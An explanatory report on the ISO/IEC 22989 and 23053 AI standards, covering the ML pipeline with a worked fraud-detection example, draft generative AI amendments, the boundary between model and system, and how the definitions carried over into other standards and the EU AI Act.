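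In the deployment stage, engineers connect the model to the live payment system. A cautious bank would first let it score payments for a month without blocking any.

**Operation.** Staff monitor the results and retrain the model when fraudsters change their habits. Monitoring is difficult because the bank may never find out whether a payment it blocked was fraudulent.

The standard devotes about two pages to modelling alone but little more than one to the last three steps combined. That emphasis was common in 2022, but developers have to look elsewhere for detailed advice on running a model after release.

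### Reading the fraud model's test results

Suppose the bank tests its model on 10,000 payments, of which 100 are fraudulent. The model flags 150 payments, and 80 of those are fraudulent.

| | Fraudulent | Genuine | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 70 | 150 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 9,830 | 9,850 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Accuracy is the share of all payments that the model classifies correctly, which here is (80 + 9,830) / 10,000, or 99.1%. This high score is misleading, because a model that flags nothing would classify every genuine payment correctly and score 99% without catching any fraud.

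Precision is the share of flagged payments that are fraudulent, 80 / 150, or 53.3%. Recall is the share of fraudulent payments that the model flags, 80 / 100, or 80%. The do-nothing model has a recall of zero, and its precision is undefined because it flags no payments. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall in one number, is 64% for the bank's model.

Clause 6.5.5 of ISO/IEC 23053 covers evaluation metrics. SC 42's specification for classifiers, ISO/IEC TS 4213 (2022), has headings for the confusion matrix (a table like the one above), accuracy, precision, recall and the F score. The bank's choice of metric depends on what a missed fraud costs compared with a declined card at a supermarket till, which none of the metrics measures.

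The results also depend on the share of fraud in the test data, which was 1% here. If fraud is only 0.1% of live payments, and the model's error rates for frauds and genuine payments stay the same, then in 100,000 live payments the model will catch 80 of the 100 frauds and wrongly flag about 706 genuine payments. Recall is still 80%, but precision drops from 53.3% to about 10%. If a supplier quotes the 53.3% without giving the share of fraud in the test data, the bank learns little about how many complaints to expect from customers whose payments are wrongly flagged.

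### The longer life cycle in ISO/IEC 22989

The pipeline fits inside the AI system life cycle in clause 6 of ISO/IEC 22989, which also applies to systems that don't learn. The life cycle stages are inception, design and development, verification and validation, deployment, operation and monitoring, continuous validation, re-evaluation, and retirement. Data acquisition, data preparation and modelling take place during design and development, and the remaining pipeline steps match life cycle stages with nearly the same names.

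The stages missing from the pipeline mostly involve decisions that a data scientist cannot make alone. At inception, the bank decides whether it needs a model at all, how much fraud it will tolerate and who is responsible for wrongly blocked cards. Continuous validation matters if the model keeps learning in use, because a test from March is little evidence of how a model performs if it has changed every night since. At re-evaluation, the bank asks whether the original objectives still make sense, and at retirement it decides what to do with the model and the customers' data. ISO/IEC 5338, *AI system life cycle processes*, covers this work in more detail.

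### The draft amendments on generative AI

Both standards came out a few months before ChatGPT, and the vocabulary had no entry for a foundation model, a large language model or a prompt. The framework starts from a task, but developers of general models collect data and train long before anyone knows most of the tasks the model will perform. Customers can then change the model's behaviour considerably by writing instructions, without going through the pipeline again.

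SC 42 is adding this material through an amendment to each standard. Work on the ISO/IEC 23053 amendment began in October 2023, according to the German standards institute's project entry. National bodies finished voting on both drafts in November 2025, but neither amendment had come out by the first half of 2026. The European catalogue entry for the ISO/IEC 23053 amendment gives a publication date of March 2027, the same as for the ISO/IEC 22989 amendment. The wording below comes from the drafts and may change.

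ISO/IEC's draft *Amendment 1: Generative AI* (2025) would define a foundation model as an AI model that people can use for, or "readily" adapt to, many different tasks within one domain or across several. A note adds that the model's uses need not involve generative AI. The EU AI Act's nearest term is "general-purpose AI model", which must be able to perform a wide range of distinct tasks competently. A model of protein structures that biologists adapt for many purposes is a foundation model under the draft, because one domain is enough, but it might well not be general-purpose under the Act.

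The draft defines a large language model as a machine learning model that "encodes the functioning of natural language" with a large number of parameters and helps with a variety of language tasks. It sets no minimum number of parameters, which is wise given how quickly the meaning of "large" has changed. The definition of a token is less successful because it describes a unit of content that a model treats as semantically meaningful, yet language models routinely split words into fragments that mean nothing by themselves.

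The draft describes a prompt as input that provides "overarching instructions on how to process the input". This description fits the standing instructions a company gives its chatbot. It fits a user's question much less well, although most people would call that a prompt too, and the draft itself mentions a "user prompt" elsewhere.

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) means fetching relevant documents and giving them to a language model along with the question. If the bank's staff ask a chatbot about the refund rules, a RAG system looks up the current policy and places it in the model's context window, the text the model can process at once. ISO/IEC present this as a way to add new knowledge without retraining. RAG also adds a source of error outside the model, since an outdated policy document will produce an outdated answer.

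The draft's new entry for self-supervised learning mainly fills a gap in the vocabulary, because the framework already covered the method in 2022. The entry describes it as applying supervised algorithms to unlabelled data using "implicit labels".

The draft describes AI alignment in a passage added to clause 5.18 but gives it no numbered definition. The passage calls it the endeavour of ensuring that the use and outcomes of AI systems are "aligned with the values and expectations of humans" and human-centric objectives. This is slightly circular and, more seriously, doesn't specify which humans count, a gap it shares with the definition of trustworthiness. The draft also treats safety alignment as a subset of alignment that consists of implementing safeguards. Alignment researchers usually mean something narrower and harder, namely getting a model to pursue the goals its developers intend,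 and a model could fail to do that even with very good safeguards in place.

The amendment to ISO/IEC 23053 is five pages long, compared with twelve for the amendment to ISO/IEC 22989. In its abstract, the German institute says only that it adds the topic of generative AI. ISO registered second amendments to both standards in late October 2025, before voting on the first amendments had closed. The second amendments were still at the earliest drafting stage in the first half of 2026. Neither ISO's entry for the framework amendment nor the Serbian institute's entry for the vocabulary amendment gives a subject, so it isn't yet clear what the two will change.

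### Where the model ends and the system begins

The draft defines an AI model as a model "used in an AI system", building on the general definition of a model as a representation. This has some odd results. Unused trained parameters on a download site become an AI model only when somebody builds them into a product, while a hand-drawn floor plan that a cleaning robot consults counts as one. The definition also doesn't help anyone decide whether a system prompt or a safety filter belongs to the model or to the system around it.

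The problem extends beyond ISO. In a March 2026 review, Sun and colleagues searched three academic databases for papers since 2012 that used a word such as "definition" or "taxonomy" within four words of "AI model", "AI system" or a synonym. They screened 896 records, kept 37 studies, and collected further definitions by hand from laws, standards and policy documents. They found 83 definitions of "AI system" and related terms, but only 43 of "AI model" and related terms. The totals count some definitions twice, and the academic search covered only English, so the imbalance matters more than the exact figures.

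Sun and colleagues also traced how the OECD's use of "model" changed. In 2019 a model was a representation of the system's environment, and the OECD had a separate term, "operational logic", for what turns inputs into outputs. In 2022 it merged the two to simplify its framework. The framework's diagram showed the model turning inputs into outputs, but the text still described it as a representation. By 2024 the OECD also counted any input-output function as a model, partly because some reinforcement learning systems choose actions without representing their environment. Sun and colleagues list five different descriptions of a model in the 2024 document, including the ISO definition.

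Their criticism of "representation" is persuasive for language models. A newly trained language model arguably represents its training text. Further training makes it more polite and helpful than that text, and so a worse representation of it, but nobody thinks this makes it less of a model.

The definitions they propose for today's neural networks are more concrete. An AI model consists of "trained parameters and their architecture", where architecture means the exact computation that turns inputs into outputs. An AI system consists of one or more models, an interface to the outside world, and the configuration that connects them and any other components. The model includes small trained add-ons that adjust its parameters, but not system prompts, retrieval databases or the temperature setting, which controls how random the output is.

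In the bank example, the fraud model produces a score for each payment, and a separate threshold determines which scores lead to a flag. If the bank sets the threshold by hand, it isn't a trained parameter, so it belongs to the system. Lowering it would catch more frauds and usually create more false alarms, without any change to the model. The 53.3% precision and 80% recall are therefore results for the model at one threshold, and a supplier who sells only the model can't promise them.

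The proposal is less clear about filters. Sun and colleagues say that a filter with trained parameters may count as part of the model, but elsewhere they treat output filters as components of the system. Their rule that parts which can't work separately form a single model suggests that a trained filter that works by itself is a second model inside the same system.

A criminal case from Shanghai shows why the boundary might matter. In September 2025 a district court convicted the two developers of AlienChat, a companion app built on another company's language model, of producing obscene materials for profit. The developers argued that the ability to write sexual content came with the model. The court treated what they had added, including changes to the system prompt and safety settings, as evidence that they had meant to elicit such content. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that the proposed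 definitions lead to the same conclusion, but the court reached it without those definitions, by asking who had made which choices.

There is a reasonable case for leaving the ISO definition loose. SC 42's vocabulary has to cover expert systems, whose rules are not trained, as well as neural networks, and a definition based on trained parameters would exclude those rules. Sun and colleagues limit their own definition to neural networks, which they consider the systems most in need of effective regulation at present, and expect their framework to remain usable for at least five to ten years. Companies don't distinguish models from systems consistently either. OpenAI and Anthropic have moved from publishing "model cards" to "system cards" as their products gained more components, while Google DeepMind's "model card" for Gemini 3 Pro also covers safety filtering at the product level. Two companies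 that need an exact boundary can write one into their contract, and a different boundary fixed in the vocabulary might only make that harder.

The argument is weaker for regulation. The EU AI Act places duties on providers of general-purpose AI models, and a company that modifies such a model may become a provider. The European Commission's guidelines suggest that this can happen when the modification uses a third of the computing power used to train the original. As Sun and colleagues point out, though, the guidelines never clearly define an AI model, and a small amount of extra training can be enough to remove a model's safeguards. The ISO draft doesn't help a company determine whether it has modified the model or only the system around it, because the result would count as an AI model under the draft in either case.

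## How the definitions spread into other standards and regulation

SC 42 wrote ISO/IEC 22989 partly for other drafters, so an imprecise definition in it can affect documents that companies are more likely to read than the standard itself. The definitions have spread by four routes. Drafters can make the standard a normative reference, which brings in its terms without reprinting them. They can also copy a definition and name the source, or adapt the wording to their own purposes. Finally, a national or regional body can adopt the whole text as its own standard. The route affects how later changes to the original, including the coming amendments on generative AI, carry over to these other documents.

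### Normative references

Clause 2 of an ISO/IEC standard lists its normative references, the documents whose content counts as part of its own requirements. Definitions in those documents can determine what the requirements apply to. ISO/IEC 42001, the management system standard, relies heavily on ISO/IEC 22989 for this. The identical Indian edition, the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — Management System* (2024), defines 26 terms of its own, from "organization" to "statement of applicability", but not "AI system". Yet clause 6.1.4 requires an organisation to have a process for assessing how its AI systems could affect individuals and societies. Entry 3.1.4 of ISO/IEC 22989 therefore determines which products need that assessment, and its definition is broad enough to include a spreadsheet that reorders paper.

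A dated reference covers only the edition cited, while an undated one covers the latest edition, including any amendments. Four SC 42 documents cite the two standards as follows, where the entry for ISO/IEC 5339 is based on its final draft of September 2023.

| Document | Subject | ISO/IEC 22989 | ISO/IEC 23053 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Management systems | Dated (2022) | Not a normative reference |
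| ISO/IEC 5338 | Life cycle processes | Dated (2022) | Undated |
| ISO/IEC 5339 | AI applications | Dated (2022) | Not a normative reference |
| ISO/IEC TS 8200 | Controllability | Dated (2022) | Undated |

When the amendment to ISO/IEC 22989 comes out, its definitions of "foundation model" and "prompt" will not automatically apply in any of these four. They will apply in ISO/IEC 8183, a standard on the data life cycle, because it cites ISO/IEC 22989 without a year (ISO/IEC, 2023). The framework's new material on generative AI will apply in ISO/IEC 5338 and TS 8200, but the matching terms in the vocabulary will not.

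ISO/IEC 42001 is better read as using the dated edition of ISO/IEC 22989 cited in its clause 2, because the purpose of that clause is to choose the edition. Someone could argue that the latest version applies instead, since clause 3 uses the terms "given in ISO/IEC 22989" without a year. But a fixed edition also suits certification, where neither the auditor nor the client wants the meaning of a requirement to change between two audits. The dated references presumably cover the corrected version of ISO/IEC 22989 that ISO and IEC issued in December 2025, because it is still the first edition of July 2022.

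### Life cycle processes and applications

ISO/IEC 5338 takes content as well as terms from ISO/IEC 22989 and ISO/IEC 23053. SC 42 started from two general engineering standards, one for systems and one for software, and added AI-specific processes from the two AI standards, including knowledge acquisition, AI data engineering and continuous validation. Continuous validation is a life cycle stage in ISO/IEC 22989, and data engineering roughly corresponds to the first two steps of the machine learning pipeline.

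A normative reference doesn't guarantee that drafters will use the terms as defined. In *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — AI system life cycle processes*, SC 42 lists "potentially autonomous" among the features that distinguish AI systems, and explains it as the ability to make "automated, complex and fast decisions" that could replace human ones. ISO/IEC 22989 calls this automation. The bank's fraud model fits the description if it blocks cards by itself, although it cannot change its own goal. The slip matters a little because SC 42 also says that such systems can need extra attention to fairness, safety and privacy. A reader who looked up "autonomous" in the vocabulary would conclude that hardly any system needs that attention.

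ISO/IEC 5339 adds the term "AI application", meaning a use of AI that operates in its stakeholders' contexts "to deliver an intended result". In the standard's final draft, SC 42 also regroups stakeholders by whether they make an application, use it or are affected by it. Data providers, who are AI partners in ISO/IEC 22989, are among the makers. The affected group includes the community, which is not one of the six groups in ISO/IEC 22989. The new grouping suits a guide for non-specialists, but a company can't assume it has the same role in both documents.

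### Roles in ISO/IEC 42001

Clause 4.1 of ISO/IEC 42001 requires an organisation to determine its roles with respect to the AI systems it develops, provides or uses. Roles are listed only in a note, and notes in ISO standards contain no requirements, so the clause doesn't prescribe a particular set.

The note keeps the six groups of ISO/IEC 22989 but adds to them. ISO/IEC 22989 has only the developer as a sub-role of AI producer, and the note adds designers, operators, deployers, testers, domain experts, procurers and several others. It refers readers to ISO/IEC 22989 for a detailed description, and also to the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The additions probably came from that framework, because they closely resemble the tasks described in one of its appendices.

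The addition of "AI deployers" is unfortunate for European readers because the note places them among the producers, while the EU AI Act treats them as users. Another note allows legal requirements specific to AI to inform the choice of roles, so a company can, and probably should, record both "AI customer" and "deployer under the AI Act" for the same product.

### Controllability, copied and then inherited

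ISO/IEC TS 8200 takes its definition of controllability from ISO/IEC 22989. According to the ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 matrix, an early draft reproduced the wording and cited a draft of ISO/IEC 22989 as the source. The published specification, ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024), has no separate entry for the term. SC 42 states that the document "inherits the definition of controllability from ISO/IEC 22989".

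SC 42 had itself copied many of the entries in its vocabulary from earlier documents. "Availability" comes from an information security standard and "control" from one on electric motor drives. The definition of trustworthiness comes from the committee's own 2020 report, with few changes beyond punctuation. Copying lets readers see the wording without opening a second document, but the copy stays the same when somebody revises the original.

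ISO/IEC 22989 defines a controllable system as one that lets "a human or another external agent" intervene. When SC 42 reused this definition in TS 8200, it replaced the quoted phrase with "controller", defined as an "authorized human or another external agent that performs a control". If an intruder can halt the CV-screening service through a security hole, the service is to that extent controllable under ISO/IEC 22989, but the intruder is not a controller under TS 8200. The new wording is better because it doesn't count a security hole as a safety feature.

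The specification also broadens the meaning of "external". SC 42 treats an AI system with built-in control functions as two systems, one that does the AI work and one that provides the control, and regards the second as the external agent. A stop mechanism inside the product can therefore count as external. The specification also adds two conditions that are not in the vocabulary. The system must be able to show its state to the controller, and it must accept and carry out the controller's instructions. SC 42 calls controllability a "technical prerequisite" of human oversight, so it does not present controllability as enough to meet Article 14 of the EU AI Act, which has other requirements.

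The definition of "control" spread less consistently. ISO/IEC 22989 defines it as purposeful action on a process to meet specified objectives. In TS 8200, controlling a system means comparing its output with the expected output and correcting any difference. In ISO/IEC 42001, a control is a measure that maintains or modifies risk, such as a policy. If an engineer and a compliance officer at the same company both report that they have controls in place, the engineer may mean a stop button and the compliance officer a document. SC 42 acknowledges part of this problem in TS 8200, noting that its own risk management guidance uses "control" in a different, organisational sense.

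### NIST and the OECD

NIST adapted its definition of an AI system from the OECD's 2019 text and ISO/IEC 22989, citing both. The definition, published in January 2023, describes an "engineered or machine-based system" that can generate outputs for a given set of objectives. "Engineered" comes from ISO and "machine-based" from the OECD. Because "or" joins the two terms, the definition is as broad as the wider one, so it does not exclude a thermostat with a bimetallic strip for lacking a computer.

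NIST took its examples of outputs from the OECD: predictions, recommendations and decisions "influencing real or virtual environments". It left out "content", which SC 42 had included six months earlier, but the list is open, so a chatbot's text can still count as an output. NIST also dropped "human-defined" before "objectives". Both of its sources had the phrase, and the OECD removed it only in November of that year.

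The final sentence of NIST's definition, on "varying levels of autonomy", follows the OECD and is the riskiest part of combining the two sources. A reader who looks up "autonomy" in ISO/IEC 22989, the other source NIST names, will find a property that almost no product has. The sentence makes sense only with the OECD's meaning. Because NIST adapted the definitions, the OECD's 2023 revision did not change NIST's text. NIST is now revising the framework and could adopt the newer wording.

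The OECD and ISO have also borrowed from each other, though ISO has borrowed more. ISO's central definition, that of an AI system, resembles the OECD's of 2019, and Annex A of ISO/IEC 22989 maps the standard's life cycle to the OECD's. The explanatory memorandum that the OECD (2024) published on its revised definition quotes ISO's definition of a model alongside others, without choosing it.

Sun and colleagues examined official documents from the EU, the United States and China published up to October 2025 and found that legislators have also mostly followed the OECD. They compare two legal definitions of an AI system, one in the EU AI Act and one in a US executive order of 2023, since rescinded. Neither uses ISO's wording. The order covered any software, hardware or tool that operates "in whole or in part using AI". Few laws, if any, seem to adopt the ISO/IEC 22989 definition directly. NIST's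 framework comes close, but it is voluntary guidance and combines ISO's definition with another.

Legislators probably preferred the OECD definition to the ISO/IEC one because governments negotiated the OECD text themselves. A law that defined its scope by an undated reference to ISO/IEC 22989 would also let a standards committee change that scope without a vote in parliament. A dated reference would avoid this, but legislators would still be relying on a definition with no clear boundary. Cost can't be the main reason for their choice, since the ISO/IEC vocabulary is free.

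### National and European adoption

The definitions have spread furthest through national adoption of the whole text. A catalogue entry for ISO/IEC 22989 lists identical national editions in Japan, Brazil, India, Norway, Poland and Spain, among other countries. Australia published its edition in August 2023. ISO/IEC 42001 cites ISO/IEC 22989 as a normative reference, and the Bureau of Indian Standards tells Indian readers to use the Indian edition instead, which contains the same definitions.

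The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC adopted both standards without modification in June 2023. Their members then had to make ISO/IEC 22989 a national standard by December 2023 and withdraw any conflicting national standards. This applied in 34 countries, including Switzerland, Türkiye and the United Kingdom, which are outside the EU.

The European vocabulary has official versions in English, French and German. A member body can translate it into another language, and the translation has the same official status. Translation could therefore also blur the distinction between similar words, such as "automation" and "autonomy".

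Adopters do not receive amendments automatically. The SIST (2023) catalogue entry for the Slovenian edition of the vocabulary links to a European draft of the generative AI amendment, which must be adopted separately. Companies in different countries could therefore work from different versions of the same standard for a while.

### Standing under the EU AI Act

A harmonised standard is a European standard made at the European Commission's request to support a law. Once the EU cites it in its Official Journal, a company that follows it is presumed to comply with the legal requirements the standard covers. Adoption by CEN and CENELEC makes a standard European, but does not by itself create this presumption.

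The European editions give no indication that either standard has this role. CEN and CENELEC adopted both a year before the EU passed the AI Act. European standards written to support a law normally mention the Commission's request in the foreword and include an annex that matches their clauses to the legal requirements. The foreword to the European vocabulary mentions no request. Slovenia's institute reissued the vocabulary in July 2026 with the December 2025 corrections, and the foreword still mentioned neither a request nor the Act.

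CEN approved the European edition of ISO/IEC 42001 in March 2026, with national adoption due by September. Its foreword does not mention the Act either, and timing can't explain the omission, because the Act had become law well before the approval. A company with the "EN" prefix on its certificate has shown only that it follows a European standard, which is less than many customers will assume.

The Commission said that its understanding of inference does not contradict the ISO entry, but this does not give ISO/IEC 22989 any authority over the Act's terms. Golpayegani and colleagues warn that the European standards now in preparation may not fully match those terms either. If a standard and the Act define a word differently, the Act's definition determines a company's legal duties.

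### What a certified company has to recheck

If the CV-screening firm holds an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, it should first check the certificate's scope. Clause 4.3 lets an organisation set the boundaries of its management system, so the certificate might cover the ranking service but not a newer tool that scores video interviews. The certificate concerns how the firm manages AI, whereas the Act's requirements for high-risk systems apply to each product.

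The firm next takes an inventory of its AI systems. The ISO definition of an AI system is so wide that a list based on it should include nearly everything the Act covers. The firm then mostly has to sort the list, and it may need legal advice about a scoring tool built on plain regression. It also has to check every role in its records against the Act's definitions, since ISO and the Act use "provider" differently.

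The difference in how risk is defined is easier to overlook because the word is familiar. ISO/IEC 42001 defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty", which can be positive or negative. ISO/IEC 22989 adds "on objectives", and strictly speaking both definitions apply. Article 3(2) of the EU AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. Possibly missing a sales target is therefore a risk in the ISO sense but not under the Act. If a wrongly rejected applicant never complains, the firm may suffer no loss, but the harm to the applicant still counts under the Act.

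The management standard does require a firm to assess consequences for individuals and societies as well as for itself. A note also permits the firm to use another definition of risk, such as the one in ISO/IEC Guide 51, a guide to safety in standards. That definition is almost the same as the Act's, so a firm that sells in the EU would save work by choosing it from the start.

The firm should also review the controls it left out. ISO/IEC 42001 has an annex of reference controls, and an organisation can exclude some of them if it justifies the exclusion in its statement of applicability, for example because its own risk assessment showed the control was unnecessary. The Act's duties for high-risk systems apply whether or not the firm considers them necessary. If the firm excluded a control because it judged the risk to applicants low, it has to check whether the Act requires the same measure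 anyway.
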